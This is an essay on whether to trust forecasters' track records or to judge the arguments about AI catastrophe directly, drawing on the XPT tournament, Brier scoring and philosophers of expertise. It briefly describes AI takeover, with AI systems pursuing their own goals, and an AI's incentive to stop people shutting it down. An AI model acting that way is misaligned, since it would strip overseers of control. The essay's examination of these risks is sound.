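# Forecasters' Track Records and the Arguments About AI Risk: When to Defer and When to Check the Reasons

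## The conflicting forecasts of AI catastrophe and two ways to judge them

Forecasts of AI catastrophe estimate the probability that artificial intelligence will, by some date, kill a large part of humanity or take control of the world from humans. AI researchers, philosophers and experienced forecasters have published many of these estimates, which differ widely. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, gives the two ends of the range. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who writes on AI safety, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning, puts it at effectively zero.

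Officials, donors and voters who need a view on the risk of AI catastrophe can't wait to see whether it happens. They can trust the people who have predicted well in the past, or they can examine the arguments for and against the danger and decide for themselves. Most people do some of each, and it's hard to know how much to rely on either.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better forecasts, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. It had 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. The term "superforecaster" comes from the Good Judgment Project, a team led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers that won a forecasting competition sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Each year the project gave the title to the top 2% of its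 volunteers, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. Superforecasters succeeded mostly on geopolitical and economic questions that would be answered within a year or two. The experts specialised in various dangers under discussion (nuclear weapons, pandemics, AI), and only about 30 of them were AI experts.

The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone, then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Later the organisers merged each superforecaster team with an expert team, and the two sides debated before submitting new forecasts. Participants could win prizes for good written rationales as well as for accuracy. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) notes that they typically put in dozens of hours. That is far more than people usually spend on a survey.

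On AI, the organisers asked about two outcomes. A "catastrophe" meant that AI caused the deaths of more than 10% of humans within five years. "Extinction" meant that AI wiped out humanity or cut it to fewer than 5,000 people. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results together with the institute, gives the median (the middle forecast) for each group:

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
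|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The AI experts thought a catastrophe by 2100 was nearly six times as likely as the superforecasters did, and extinction about eight times as likely. For 2030, the ratios are 35 for catastrophe and 200 for extinction, though forecasters may not mean a figure as small as one in a million precisely.

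These results are easy to misquote because the tournament also asked about catastrophe from all causes, including nuclear war and pandemics. The forecasts on that question were higher. The median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

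Disagreement about how soon powerful AI would arrive accounts for only part of the gap between the two groups. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI cheap and able enough to replace human labour entirely) had arrived by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', though the sample included only a little over 20 experts.

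The tournament may also have drawn experts who were more worried about AI than a random sample would have been. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to a passage from the full report that a reader quoted in a comment on the institute's announcement. The 42% figure covers experts on every subject, not just AI, but many in the effective altruism movement regard AI as one of the gravest dangers there is. This doesn't show that the experts were wrong. Some may have joined the movement because they had already examined the arguments and found them convincing, in which case their worry came from the kind of examination we want from experts.

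A reader doesn't always have to choose between the groups. Hadshar reports that both gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among existential risks. The superforecasters put nuclear weapons first only when the survey after the tournament asked how to spend $50 billion from scratch. But a government deciding whether to halt a line of research, or a person deciding whether to change careers, may need to know whether the risk is closer to 2% or 12%.

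### A warning from 2026

The XPT's forecasts stopped on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Some prominent researchers now give far higher numbers. One of them is Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training chatbots on human ratings. He heads the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit, and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In November 2026 he opened a series of public lectures in Toronto by saying that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him explaining that in a takeover, AI systems pursuing their own goals would "call the shots", and a person who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He said the chance of this within three years is "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

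Christiano was more exact about the short term the following week in a podcast interview, Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026). He put the risk of takeover over the next year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". Constantin reported in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026) that Christiano was speaking as a private citizen, not for the board.

The XPT asked about a slightly different event from a takeover in this sense. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die in a takeover, but a loss of control in which nobody died would also count. He also had four more years of evidence, and some XPT participants might give very different answers today. Even so, the estimates are far apart. In 2022 the superforecasters gave 0.01% to an AI catastrophe by 2030 and the AI experts gave 0.35%, while Christiano gives about 10% to a takeover within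 a single year. Someone who simply adopts another person's estimate could end up with one a thousand times higher or lower, depending on whose they choose.

### Credence, deference and argument

A *credence* is the probability a person gives to a claim. Someone who thinks there is a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 has a credence of 12% in that claim. *Deference* means moving one's credence towards another person's because that person holds it, without checking the reasons. A reader who starts at 1%, hears that the AI experts said 12%, and moves to 5% has partly deferred to them.

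An *object-level argument* is a reason to believe or doubt a claim itself, rather than a reason to trust whoever makes it. The XPT teams exchanged many of these. One was that an advanced AI might have an incentive to stop people from shutting it down. Another, on the opposite side, was that millions of people live in very remote places, and killing them would take an AI a lot of effort for little gain.

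Experts play a part in both ways of judging a forecast. A reader who follows Christiano's argument, tests it and accepts it has learned from Christiano without deferring to him. An argument can sometimes make the speaker's reputation irrelevant. For a mathematician who has checked every line of a proof, the proof *screens off* the author's fame, meaning that the fame adds no further evidence that the result is correct. It is much less clear whether arguments about AI are ever good enough to do this.

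It also helps to distinguish two kinds of credence. An *independent impression* is what a person would believe from their own reasoning alone. An *all-things-considered view* is what they believe after adjusting for the views of others. For example, Anna might have an independent impression of 20% for an AI catastrophe but an all-things-considered view of 8%, because she lowers her credence out of respect for the superforecasters.

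The difference matters when people pool their opinions. If Anna tells Ben only "8%", and Ben has already lowered his own figure because of the superforecasters, he will count their opinion twice, once directly and once through her. In the XPT, the forecasts people made alone were close to independent impressions, and the ones they made after discussion were nearer to all-things-considered views. However, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that neither group materially changed the other's forecasts.

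### How to score a forecast

Anyone who wants to defer to good forecasters needs a way to identify them. One measure is *calibration*, how closely their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A forecaster is well calibrated at 90% if it rains on nine out of ten of the days they gave a 90% chance of rain. But calibration alone isn't enough, because in a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster could say "30%" every morning and be perfectly calibrated without helping anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

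The Brier score captures both calibration and this missing informativeness. It is the squared difference between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

score = (*p* − *o*)²

Lower is better. A 90% forecast that comes true scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01. A 90% forecast that fails scores (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, or 81 times as much. Someone who answers "50%" to everything gets 0.25 every time. (The Good Judgment Project used the original version of the score, which adds the squared error on "it won't happen" as well. For a yes-or-no question this doubles every figure, to 0.02 and 1.62 in the example, and leaves the ranking of forecasters unchanged.)

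The reason for squaring is that it makes honesty the best policy. If an event truly has probability *q* and the forecaster states *p*, the average score works out as

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

The first term on the right reflects how uncertain the event is, and the forecaster cannot change it. The second term is zero only when *p* equals *q*. A person who believes 90% and says 90% can therefore expect a score of 0.09, but if they say 99% instead, they can expect about 0.098. Over hundreds of questions, small differences like this add up, and skill becomes easier to distinguish from luck.

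With AI catastrophe there aren't hundreds of questions. If no catastrophe happens by 2100, the superforecasters' 2.13% will score about 0.0005 and the AI experts' 12% about 0.014. If one does happen, the scores will be about 0.96 and 0.77. Either way the verdict rests on a single outcome, 78 years after the forecasts, and a forecaster who was right about the risk could easily come out behind one who was wrong. (On the extinction question, a "yes" would leave nobody to do the sums.)

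The XPT's organisers tried to get round this with *reciprocal scoring*. For questions about years after 2030, they asked participants to predict what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and rewarded those who came closest. Hadshar cites some evidence that people who are good at this also tend to be accurate over short periods, but it's unclear whether the same holds over decades. The method may also reward knowing one's colleagues. The superforecasters did better than the experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small social group whose members had already discussed forecasts with one another at length.

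### Scored and informal records

A *scored record* is a set of dated, numerical forecasts on questions with agreed outcomes, graded by a fixed rule such as the Brier score. Superforecasters have one by definition. Most people who have shaped opinion about AI risk are better known for an *informal record*, which consists of statements and judgements that were not numerical forecasts and that others grade in hindsight.

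Informal records are much harder to judge. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer after whom the Toronto lectures are named, told the same audience that throughout his career he and his peers had assumed it would be good for neural networks to become more intelligent than humans, as Field reports in *'Sock puppets'* (2026). He no longer thinks so. Readers could count this against him, as a decades-long mistake about the central question of his field, or in his favour, since he changed his mind in public even though this cast some doubt on his life's work. There is no rule agreed beforehand for deciding between these readings. Christiano told Patel that he was "generally very happy" with many of his past predictions about AI, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026). Some of those predictions may have had numbers and dates attached,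 but his own overall impression of them is still an informal grade.

Even an excellent scored record doesn't show how well a forecaster's accuracy will *transfer* from one kind of question to another. Someone who is good at forecasting elections may or may not be good at forecasting AI. The XPT has provided only limited evidence on this so far. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on the questions that have resolved, and accuracy had no clear relation to beliefs about long-run risk.

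### Four positions

People fall roughly into four camps on what to do in this situation. Some think readers should lean towards the people with the best forecasting records, because past accuracy is the most reliable sign of good judgement. Others think readers can inspect the arguments about AI for themselves, and should judge those instead of the people who make them. A third group would defer to whole worldviews (connected sets of beliefs about how the world works) and what these imply for action, because a single probability carries little information outside its worldview. The fourth group thinks that no probability of AI catastrophe, whether from a forecaster, an expert or the reader's own reasoning, is well enough grounded to deserve much weight.

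## The case for trusting people with good forecasting records

The case for relying on forecasting records starts from the observation that most readers can't tell which of two experts has the better argument, but can sometimes find out which one has been right before. People can accept this and still think that arguments have some value.

### Goldman's novice

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, describes a novice who hears two experts contradict each other and doesn't know enough to judge between them. He asks whether the novice can have good grounds for trusting one over the other without becoming an expert too. He considers five kinds of evidence:

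- the arguments each expert gives
- how many other experts agree with each of them
- what third parties think of their expertise, including the degrees and other credentials they hold
- signs that either has an interest or a bias
- their past track records

The experts' arguments are hard for a novice to use because they rest largely on what Goldman calls *esoteric* statements, which the novice can't check. The novice can still see whether one expert answers every objection while the other never does, which is some evidence that the first has greater expertise. But quick, smooth answers may just reflect good coaching.

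Counting experts is risky too, because they may have copied one another. Suppose experts X and Y both believe a claim H. On learning this, the novice should multiply the odds of H by

[P(X believes H, if H is true) / P(X believes H, if H is false)] × [P(Y agrees with X, if H is true) / P(Y agrees with X, if H is false)]

If X is three times as likely to believe H when it's true as when it's false, X's belief triples the odds of H. If Y is just as reliable and reached the same belief separately, the two beliefs together raise the odds ninefold. But if X is a guru and Y a devoted follower who will agree whether H is true or false, Y's opinion adds nothing, and neither would the opinions of a thousand more followers. Goldman shows that the same is true of someone who goes along with X only 80% of the time, if they do so regardless of whether X is right. The XPT's 89 superforecasters had exchanged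 views, so their forecasts aren't 89 independent opinions. The opinions of AI experts who have read the same few books may not be independent either.

Bias is often easier to spot. Goldman cites a study which found that 38% of nonprofit-sponsored reports on new cancer drugs reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. But a novice will struggle to detect a bias that a whole field shares.

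Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence about which experts to trust. He argues that novices can check an expert's record even if they can't answer the field's questions themselves, because a statement that only experts can assess at one time may be easy for anyone to check at another. Few people in 2000 could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone in the city will be able to check by looking up. If an astronomer keeps getting such predictions right, a novice who knows no astronomy can infer that the astronomer has special knowledge. This inference is especially convincing when there were countless possible answers, as with the steps needed to land a spacecraft on the moon. The novice can then extend some trust to people whom a proven expert has trained or vouches for.

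He admits that novices can only occasionally find out the track records of the experts they are considering. For AI catastrophe, novices can for now check only an expert's predictions about other things.

Superforecasters already have many scored forecasts. AI Impacts reports that in the Good Judgment Project, teams of ordinary forecasters beat the crowd by about 10%, prediction markets beat those teams by about 20%, and teams of superforecasters beat the markets by 15% to 30%. These figures appear to be reductions in Brier score. Combined, they would put the superforecasters' score 39% to 50% below the crowd's.

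*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), by the forum users technicalities and Misha_Yagudin and the research consultancy Arb, finds sound evidence that good forecasting teams outdo crowds and simple statistical rules. It treats the claim that they also beat experts separately, and notes that most of the excitement about superforecasting comes from that claim. Warren Hatch, who runs the company that sells superforecasters' services, says the best results come from using superforecasters and experts together.

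### One's own opinion as one among many

A reader who has studied the arguments about AI will also have an opinion. Gregory Lewis (2017), in *In defence of epistemic modesty*, argues that the reader should give it no more weight than the opinion of anyone equally reliable, and less than that of anyone more reliable.

In Lewis's main example, Adam and Beatrice are equally good at identifying trees. After discussing one tree at length, Adam is 80% sure it's an oak and Beatrice 40%. Oliver, who knows nothing about trees but knows that the two are equally reliable, should say 60%. The Brier score, where lower is better, shows why. Suppose the right probability is equally likely to be Adam's or Beatrice's. If Oliver says 80%, he adds nothing to his expected score when Adam is right and (0.8 − 0.4)² = 0.16 when Beatrice is, or 0.08 on average. If he says 60%, he adds only 0.04 in either case. Lewis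 thinks Adam should also say 60%, because Adam's opinion isn't more accurate just because it's his own.

Lewis points out that Adam's 80% already takes the leaves into account, so he doesn't waste what he has seen by ignoring it now. If he moves to 60% and then edges back up because the leaves still look like oak leaves to him, he has counted them twice.

In Lewis's simple model, the average of ten people's guesses has about a third of one person's typical error, and the average of a hundred has a tenth. The error shrinks this much only if people's mistakes are independent and scattered around the truth. If half of the variance in their errors comes from a mistake they all share, even an infinitely large crowd reduces the typical error by only about 29%. AI forecasters could easily share a mistake, for example if they all assume that the coming decades will resemble past ones.

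Lewis argues that people should defer almost completely to those who know much more than they do, just as someone with a sundial should ignore it when an atomic clock is available. He says superforecasters might deserve this deference, but thinks subject experts more often do. His argument therefore doesn't favour the XPT's superforecasters over its AI experts. His rule of thumb is to find the most plausible group of experts, believe them if they agree, and have little confidence in any answer if they don't. A reader who applied this rule to AI catastrophe wouldn't be confident in either the superforecasters' 2% or the experts' 12%.

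Lewis asks people who reject expert opinion, "How are you better?" If critics show that the experts have a poor forecasting record but don't have a better one themselves in the same field, they have removed only one of the experts' advantages, and the experts probably still know more. Critics who think they have a decisive new argument should publish it and see whether the experts change their minds. The XPT was a fair trial of this kind, and neither group changed the other's views much. By Lewis's standard, both sides should have concluded that their arguments were weaker than they had thought.

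### Replacing one's own reasons

Lewis gives the reader's opinion some weight in the average, even if very little. Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law, and Linda Zagzebski, who works on the theory of knowledge, would sometimes leave it out. Raz argued that a legitimate authority gives people *pre-emptive* reasons, which replace their own reasons instead of being added to them. A driver who accepts the authority of the law stops at a red light because the law requires it, and doesn't weigh this against being late for work. Zagzebski applies the idea to belief. If I judge that I'm more likely to reach the truth by believing an authority than by working it out myself, she argues, I should adopt the authority's belief and set my own evidence aside.

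Jennifer Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, calls the main argument for this view the Track Record Argument. In Raz's version, a man knows that an adviser is right more often than he is, but he makes up his own mind first and then leans some way towards the adviser. He errs at the adviser's rate when he ends up agreeing with the adviser, and at his own, higher rate when he still disagrees. Raz concludes that he can match the adviser's accuracy only by deferring every time.

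Zagzebski supports this with experiments in which subjects guess whether a light will flash red or green. If it flashes green 75% of the time, rats learn to choose green every time, and they are right 75% of the time. Humans choose green only about 75% of the time, so if they can't tell which rounds will be green, they are right 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5% of the time.

Lackey's most serious objection is that people who have set their own evidence aside can't notice when an authority goes badly wrong. She imagines a churchgoer who regards a pastor as an authority on morals. The pastor announces that women are morally inferior to men. Everything else the churchgoer knows about men and women shows that this is outrageous, but the churchgoer is no longer supposed to use that knowledge. Zagzebski replies that if a doctor prescribes 4,000 pills an hour for life, the patient can stop treating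 the doctor as an authority, because the patient is surer that this is too many pills than that the doctor is a good guide. Lackey answers that the patient is then weighing evidence, since they can only reach this conclusion by comparing the prescription with what they already know.

A reader who deferred to the superforecasters in this way would be in the churchgoer's position, unable to find out whether they had misread the question or had never come across the main argument for the danger. The pre-emption view also gives no guidance when two authorities disagree, as happened in the XPT. Lackey warns that people who defer for years and then lose faith in their authority will have little evidence of their own to fall back on.

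She also thinks some policies are better than the rats', such as following the authority except when one is certain that the authority is wrong. I think this is right for the 4,000 pills but not in general. Making exceptions improves accuracy only if the reader is right more often than the authority in those cases, and feeling certain doesn't guarantee that. As Lewis observes, most crackpots have a story about why the mainstream fails to recognise them.

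Lackey would rather treat experts as advisers, the way a jury treats expert witnesses. Jurors hear experts from both sides and weigh their testimony along with the other evidence. A good record still has some value because reliability matters in an adviser, but the ability to explain the reasons and answer questions about them matters too.

Arnon Keren, in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, largely accepts pre-emption but distinguishes laws from experts. A law requiring everyone to drive on the left gives people a new reason to do so. Experts can only pass on reasons they already have, so people who defer to an expert with no good reason for a belief don't gain one. The superforecasters' estimate of a 0.38% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 is therefore only as credible as their reasons for it, however well they have forecast elections.

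### What counts as a record

Deferring to good forecasters also depends on being able to recognise them. *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (Jotto999, 2022), a post on the forum LessWrong, complained that people in the AI debate were taking credit for records they didn't have. It mainly criticised Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent voice warning of AI catastrophe. Under its proposed standard, any forecaster who wants prestige must register forecasts in advance, word them clearly enough that people will agree on whether the event happened, give probabilities, and make enough forecasts to rule out a fluke.

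As an example of the problem, Jotto999's post describes a financial pundit who keeps warning that something bad is brewing and a recession may be coming, but says nobody can know when. Whenever the market falls, the pundit claims to have predicted it.

Registering predictions in advance would stop the pundit from searching through old remarks after a crash and presenting the best one as a prediction. Clear wording would settle whether a bad fortnight for shares counts as the trouble the pundit predicted. But such wording is hard to write. Even Metaculus, a forecasting site that writes detailed rules for its questions, had one about artificial general intelligence with ambiguities that could have made it impossible to resolve.

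Probabilities matter because "we may be headed for a recession" could mean 5% or 60%, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for it. The last requirement deals with luck. A person who guesses at random on five yes-or-no questions has a 1 in 32 chance of getting them all right. Among 1,000 pundits who do this, about 31 will have perfect records, and television producers are likely to invite those 31.

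### Superforecasters as a starting point

Thomas Larsen, a co-author of the AI forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, thinks superforecasters' views on AI risk should have very little influence on anyone, partly because superforecasters have underestimated AI progress. One reply is that these errors count against them, but their views should still be the starting point. On this view, readers should shift weight to the experts who have done better as evidence of superforecasters' mistakes comes in. The disagreement is then about how much weight to shift.

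The case for starting with people who have good forecasting records is that the world is very hard to predict and people often overrate expertise in complicated fields. AI's effects depend on the technology, regulation and how fast businesses adopt it, and nobody has a proven record on all three. A "domain expert" may just be someone with strong opinions about a complicated subject. The lack of a clear expert doesn't give readers much reason to trust themselves instead, because if nobody's judgement on a question can be tested, theirs can't be either.

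Readers can partly calculate how much weight to shift from one group of forecasters to another. For example, a reader might start with an 80% chance that superforecasters are the better guide to AI and a 20% chance that AI experts are. Both groups forecast whether AI systems will pass five difficult tests by the end of the year. The superforecasters give the systems a 20% chance of passing each test, the experts give them a 50% chance, and the systems pass all five. If the five results are independent, the odds in favour of the experts rise by a factor of (0.5/0.2)⁵, or about 98, and the probability that they are the better guide rises from 20% to 96%.

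But a single unexpected advance in AI could explain all five results. If the reader treats them as one piece of evidence, the odds go up by a factor of only 2.5, and trust in the experts rises to 38%.

If the reader uses these weights to average the XPT's medians for AI catastrophe by 2100, the estimate starts at 4.1%. It rises to 5.9% if the five results count as one, and to 11.6% if they count separately. Both higher figures assume that whoever is better at forecasting test results is also better at forecasting catastrophe, which may not be true.

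The same reply suggests that people should argue from their own reasoning but act in a way that allows for the chance that others are right. People would then keep sharing their independent impressions and could learn from one another's arguments, without anyone having to stake a career or a budget on an untested view.

### When the approach works

We need to see a forecaster's results on many resolved questions before we can defer to them because of their record. AI systems may soon have far longer records than people can, because a system that can forecast thousands of questions a year will quickly build up a scored record. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a startup founder whose system reportedly turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. But readers who fear that AI systems might deceive people will be less willing to consult one about AI catastrophe,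 however good its score.

The questions also have to be relevant to the one the reader cares about. Some people dismiss short-term records because they think these reveal nothing about long-term judgement. Jotto999 replies that people who are well calibrated on three-year questions about AI may still do no better than chance over thirty years, but are more likely to forecast well over that period than people who haven't managed even the three-year questions. This is a reason to prefer one forecaster to another, but not to think that either can forecast well over thirty years.

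Finally, readers should defer only if they can't do better themselves. In a comment on Jotto999's post, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*, said that his forecasts about artificial general intelligence were better than the typical Metaculus forecast. He still thought it reasonable for outsiders who don't know the literature on AI to defer to Metaculus over him. These views are consistent because outsiders can't easily check whether he is right about himself. But he has to judge his own ability, as does any reader who decides to stop deferring.

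## The case for judging the arguments directly

People usually defer to experts because experts have seen evidence or understood reasons that others haven't. Once an expert has set out those reasons in full and the listener has followed them, it matters much less who the expert is. On this view, readers should spend their time on the arguments about AI catastrophe rather than the forecasting records of the people who make them.

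### How an argument screens off authority

*Argument Screens Off Authority* (Yudkowsky, 2007) puts the case for judging arguments directly in terms of probability. Arthur hears a surprising statement about rocks from Barry, a famous geologist, and an equally surprising one from Charles, a fourteen-year-old with a long arrest record. Knowing only this, Arthur gives Barry's statement a 90% probability and Charles's 10%. He then asks each of them for a full technical case. The two cases are equally good and the references check out, so Barry's fame should now give his statement at most a slight advantage.

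Arguments still matter once the speakers' credentials are known. Suppose David gives a convincing argument for a statement about physics, while Ernie gives a poor one for a different statement and says it's the best anyone could give. If Arthur then learns that both are physicists, or that both are clowns, David's statement is still far more plausible.

Yudkowsky explains the asymmetry with a garden sprinkler. It runs for ten minutes at a time and makes the pavement slippery after the first minute, so whenever it's on there is a 90% chance that the pavement is slippery. It's on for 10% of the night. Someone who knows only that it's night should therefore say 9%, and someone who also knows that the sprinkler is on should say 90%. The time of day affects the pavement only by way of the sprinkler, so anyone who already knows about the sprinkler learns nothing more from the clock:

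P(slippery | night, sprinkler on) = P(slippery | sprinkler on)

Statisticians call this *conditional independence*. Yudkowsky thinks expert opinion works similarly. If a claim is true, there will tend to be good arguments for it, and those arguments will tend to persuade experts. An expert's belief is then evidence for the claim only because it suggests that good arguments exist. For a listener who already has the arguments,

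P(true | argument, expert's belief) = P(true | argument)

Yudkowsky adds that this never holds exactly in practice. A leading expert is more likely to know about any counterevidence, and a listener can't make up for that by studying the evidence the expert did mention. Judging some steps in an argument may also take thirty years of experience. Yudkowsky would trust a statement about probability slightly more from E. T. Jaynes, a physicist who wrote on the subject, than the same statement from himself. But he also found a small mistake in one of Jaynes's books, and in that case he trusted the algebra over Jaynes.

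The economist Robin Hanson objected in a comment on the essay that experts rarely give full technical cases to people who can follow them, and that the arguments they do give are often a small part of what convinced them. An expert's belief is therefore still evidence about the arguments the listener hasn't heard. Yudkowsky conceded this but thought people generally trust authority too much when they could partly check the arguments. A commenter writing in 2024 thought the opposite mistake had become common. Popular cranks often out-argue experts in front of an audience, and a partial check can miss a single flaw that makes an argument fail.

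Yudkowsky made an exception for global warming. He wrote that people who try to check the evidence themselves will do even worse than people who try to choose an authority, because so many observations bear on the question. There are far fewer observations to check on AI catastrophe, but the arguments are long and nobody has reduced them to algebra.

### When screening off fails

Suppose a reader goes through an argument for AI catastrophe and finds no flaw. She never sees a flaw where there isn't one, but she misses real flaws 40% of the time. The speaker's arguments are usually sound 30% of the time. Out of 100 such arguments, the 30 sound ones pass her check, and so do 28 of the 70 flawed ones. The chance that this one is sound is therefore 30/58, or 52%. In general, if *s* is the speaker's usual rate of sound arguments and *m* is the share of flaws the reader misses,

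P(sound | no flaw found) = *s* / [*s* + (1 − *s*)*m*]

| Speaker's arguments usually sound | Reader misses 40% of flaws | Reader misses 5% of flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of the time | 52% | 90% |
| 70% of the time | 85% | 98% |

The worse speaker's argument is 33 percentage points more likely to be flawed than the better speaker's if the reader is careless, but only about 8 points more likely if she is careful. The speakers' records therefore matter less as the reader gets better at checking, though they still matter unless she catches every flaw. Even when she misses only 5% of flaws, the worse speaker's argument is about five times as likely to be flawed (10% against 2%), which could matter a lot if she's about to make a career decision based on it.

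She also needs to know how reliably she spots flaws. Someone who misses 40% of them won't feel any less sure than someone who misses 5%, because neither notices the ones they miss.

### Yudkowsky against modesty

Under Lewis's epistemic modesty, people should treat their own opinion as one among many. Yudkowsky attacked views of this kind in his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*. In its opening chapter, *Inadequacy and Modesty*, he sides with economics bloggers who thought the Bank of Japan was making a terrible mistake. A modest person would look for reasons why the bank might be right, such as Japan's ageing population or huge government debt, and ask what an amateur could know that the bank's economists didn't.

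His main objection is that modesty ignores useful information. People should judge their own reliability using everything they know about how they think, including their training and past mistakes. The modest thinker he describes uses only a very general fact, such as "I think my reasoning is better than average". Most crackpots think the same about themselves, so the modest thinker assumes they are as likely to be wrong as a crackpot is.

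Yudkowsky applies the same rule to dreams. Dreamers often believe they're awake. If a third of the moments when people believe they're awake occur in dreams, the rule implies a one in three chance that you're asleep now. But a waking person has evidence that a dreamer lacks, and needn't ignore it just because the dreamer can't use it. Yudkowsky also asked a defender of modesty, who didn't believe in God, why he disagreed with most people. The defender answered "just no", and so relied on his own judgement about whose opinions to count.

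These examples work best against the idea that everyone's opinion deserves equal weight. Lewis instead weights people's opinions by how reliable they are, and a reader can know a lot about how reliable dreamers are. But someone has to decide who is reliable, and a reader who averages people's views on that question still has to decide whose views to include.

One objection to Yudkowsky's advice is that a crackpot could use it to ignore every physicist alive. Yudkowsky replies that crackpots can misuse any rule of thought, just as programmers can easily write bad code in every existing language. This is true, but it doesn't help readers who are worried that they might be the crackpot. In *Living in an Inadequate World*, a later chapter, he warns that sloppy thinkers will find a reason to dismiss the experts whenever they look for one.

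Yudkowsky does defer to some people. His colleague Anna Salamon once told him to improvise a class on sunk costs (money or time already spent, which shouldn't affect what to do next) instead of writing a detailed script. She understood his reasons for wanting a script and still advised against it, but he trusted his own judgement and spent two months on a script that failed. After that he became much more hesitant to disagree with her. He points out that anyone going by track records would have backed him, since he had the more impressive record in teaching people to reason. But he also learned to trust Salamon from a track record, and his consisted of a single failed class, which would hardly count under the standards that Jotto999 proposed for forecasters.

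He says he would take modesty more seriously if he saw modest people outperform others. Readers of the book replied that forecasting tournaments provide some evidence of this, because the average of many forecasts usually beats nearly all the contributors. One reader compared independent thinkers to active traders, who make market prices more accurate but lose money as a group. People who work out their own views on AI may likewise improve the general debate but still be unwise to bet on their conclusions.

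### Kelly on who reasoned well

If Adam is 80% sure that a tree is an oak and Beatrice is 40% sure, Lewis would have them both move to 60%. The philosopher Thomas Kelly thinks the right response also depends on who interpreted the leaves correctly. He argued in 2005 that if two equally able people have the same evidence and only one reasons from it properly, that person needn't move toward the other's view just because the other made a mistake.

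Kelly later softened this view. He now treats other people's opinions as evidence too, so what Adam should believe depends on both the leaves and Beatrice's opinion. Whichever of them reasoned well should still adjust their belief less. If many people reach the same conclusion independently, their agreement can outweigh almost anything one person sees in the leaves.

His argument against always splitting the difference starts from a case where both people are wrong. Suppose the leaves support only a 30% chance that the tree is an oak, but Adam says 70% and Beatrice says 90%. If meeting in the middle were all they had to do, they would become fully reasonable by moving to 80%. But neither has looked at the leaves again, and Adam has moved further from the 30% that the evidence supports.

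Adam and Beatrice each think they're the one who reasoned well. Kelly explains what makes a response reasonable, but not how to find out whose response was. On Kelly's view, the XPT's AI experts were right to stay near 12% despite their disagreement with the superforecasters if they had understood the arguments correctly, and the superforecasters were right to stay near 2% if they had. A bystander can only tell which group did by examining the arguments, so Kelly's view doesn't help a bystander who can't do that.

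### Larsen's four grounds for deference

Larsen thinks deference is sometimes justified, but he gives superforecasters' views on AI risk very little weight. He lists four grounds for deferring to someone and argues that none of them applies to superforecasters on AI.

A demonstrated record of forecasting AI well is one reason to judge the arguments directly. Larsen says superforecasters have greatly underestimated AI systems' progress on benchmarks (standard tests of ability), and that their skill in geopolitics hasn't carried over to AI. In an open contest to forecast AI developments in 2025, all the leading entrants he recognised specialised in AI risk. He admits this is a biased sample, and he doesn't know whether any superforecasters took part.

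People can also deserve trust because their field strongly selects for true beliefs. Larsen would believe a mathematician's surprising claim about mathematics without following the proof, because people who keep getting mathematics wrong don't become mathematicians. He would be slower to believe a philosopher or a sociologist, whose claims are harder to verify. He thinks selection for superforecasters is much weaker than for mathematicians. Another forecaster in the same discussion guessed that 30% to 60% of full-time AI safety staff could qualify as superforecasters if they put in the time.

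Larsen's third ground for trusting someone's judgment is that they consistently make arguments that hold up. If a person has often changed your mind with clear reasons, you can trust their conclusions even when you can't follow every step. Larsen has talked to a few superforecasters about AI and found them smart and reasonable but not very knowledgeable. They mostly argued from base rates, for example that new technologies have very rarely threatened to wipe out humanity. He considers this the wrong base rate because he thinks a very capable AI would be more like a new, smarter species than like earlier technologies. He suggests that anyone who defers to superforecasters meet one and see whether their arguments make technical sense.

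Finally, it makes sense to defer to someone who is honest and much smarter than you. Larsen doesn't think becoming a superforecaster shows that someone fits this description any more than a perfect score on a university entrance exam does.

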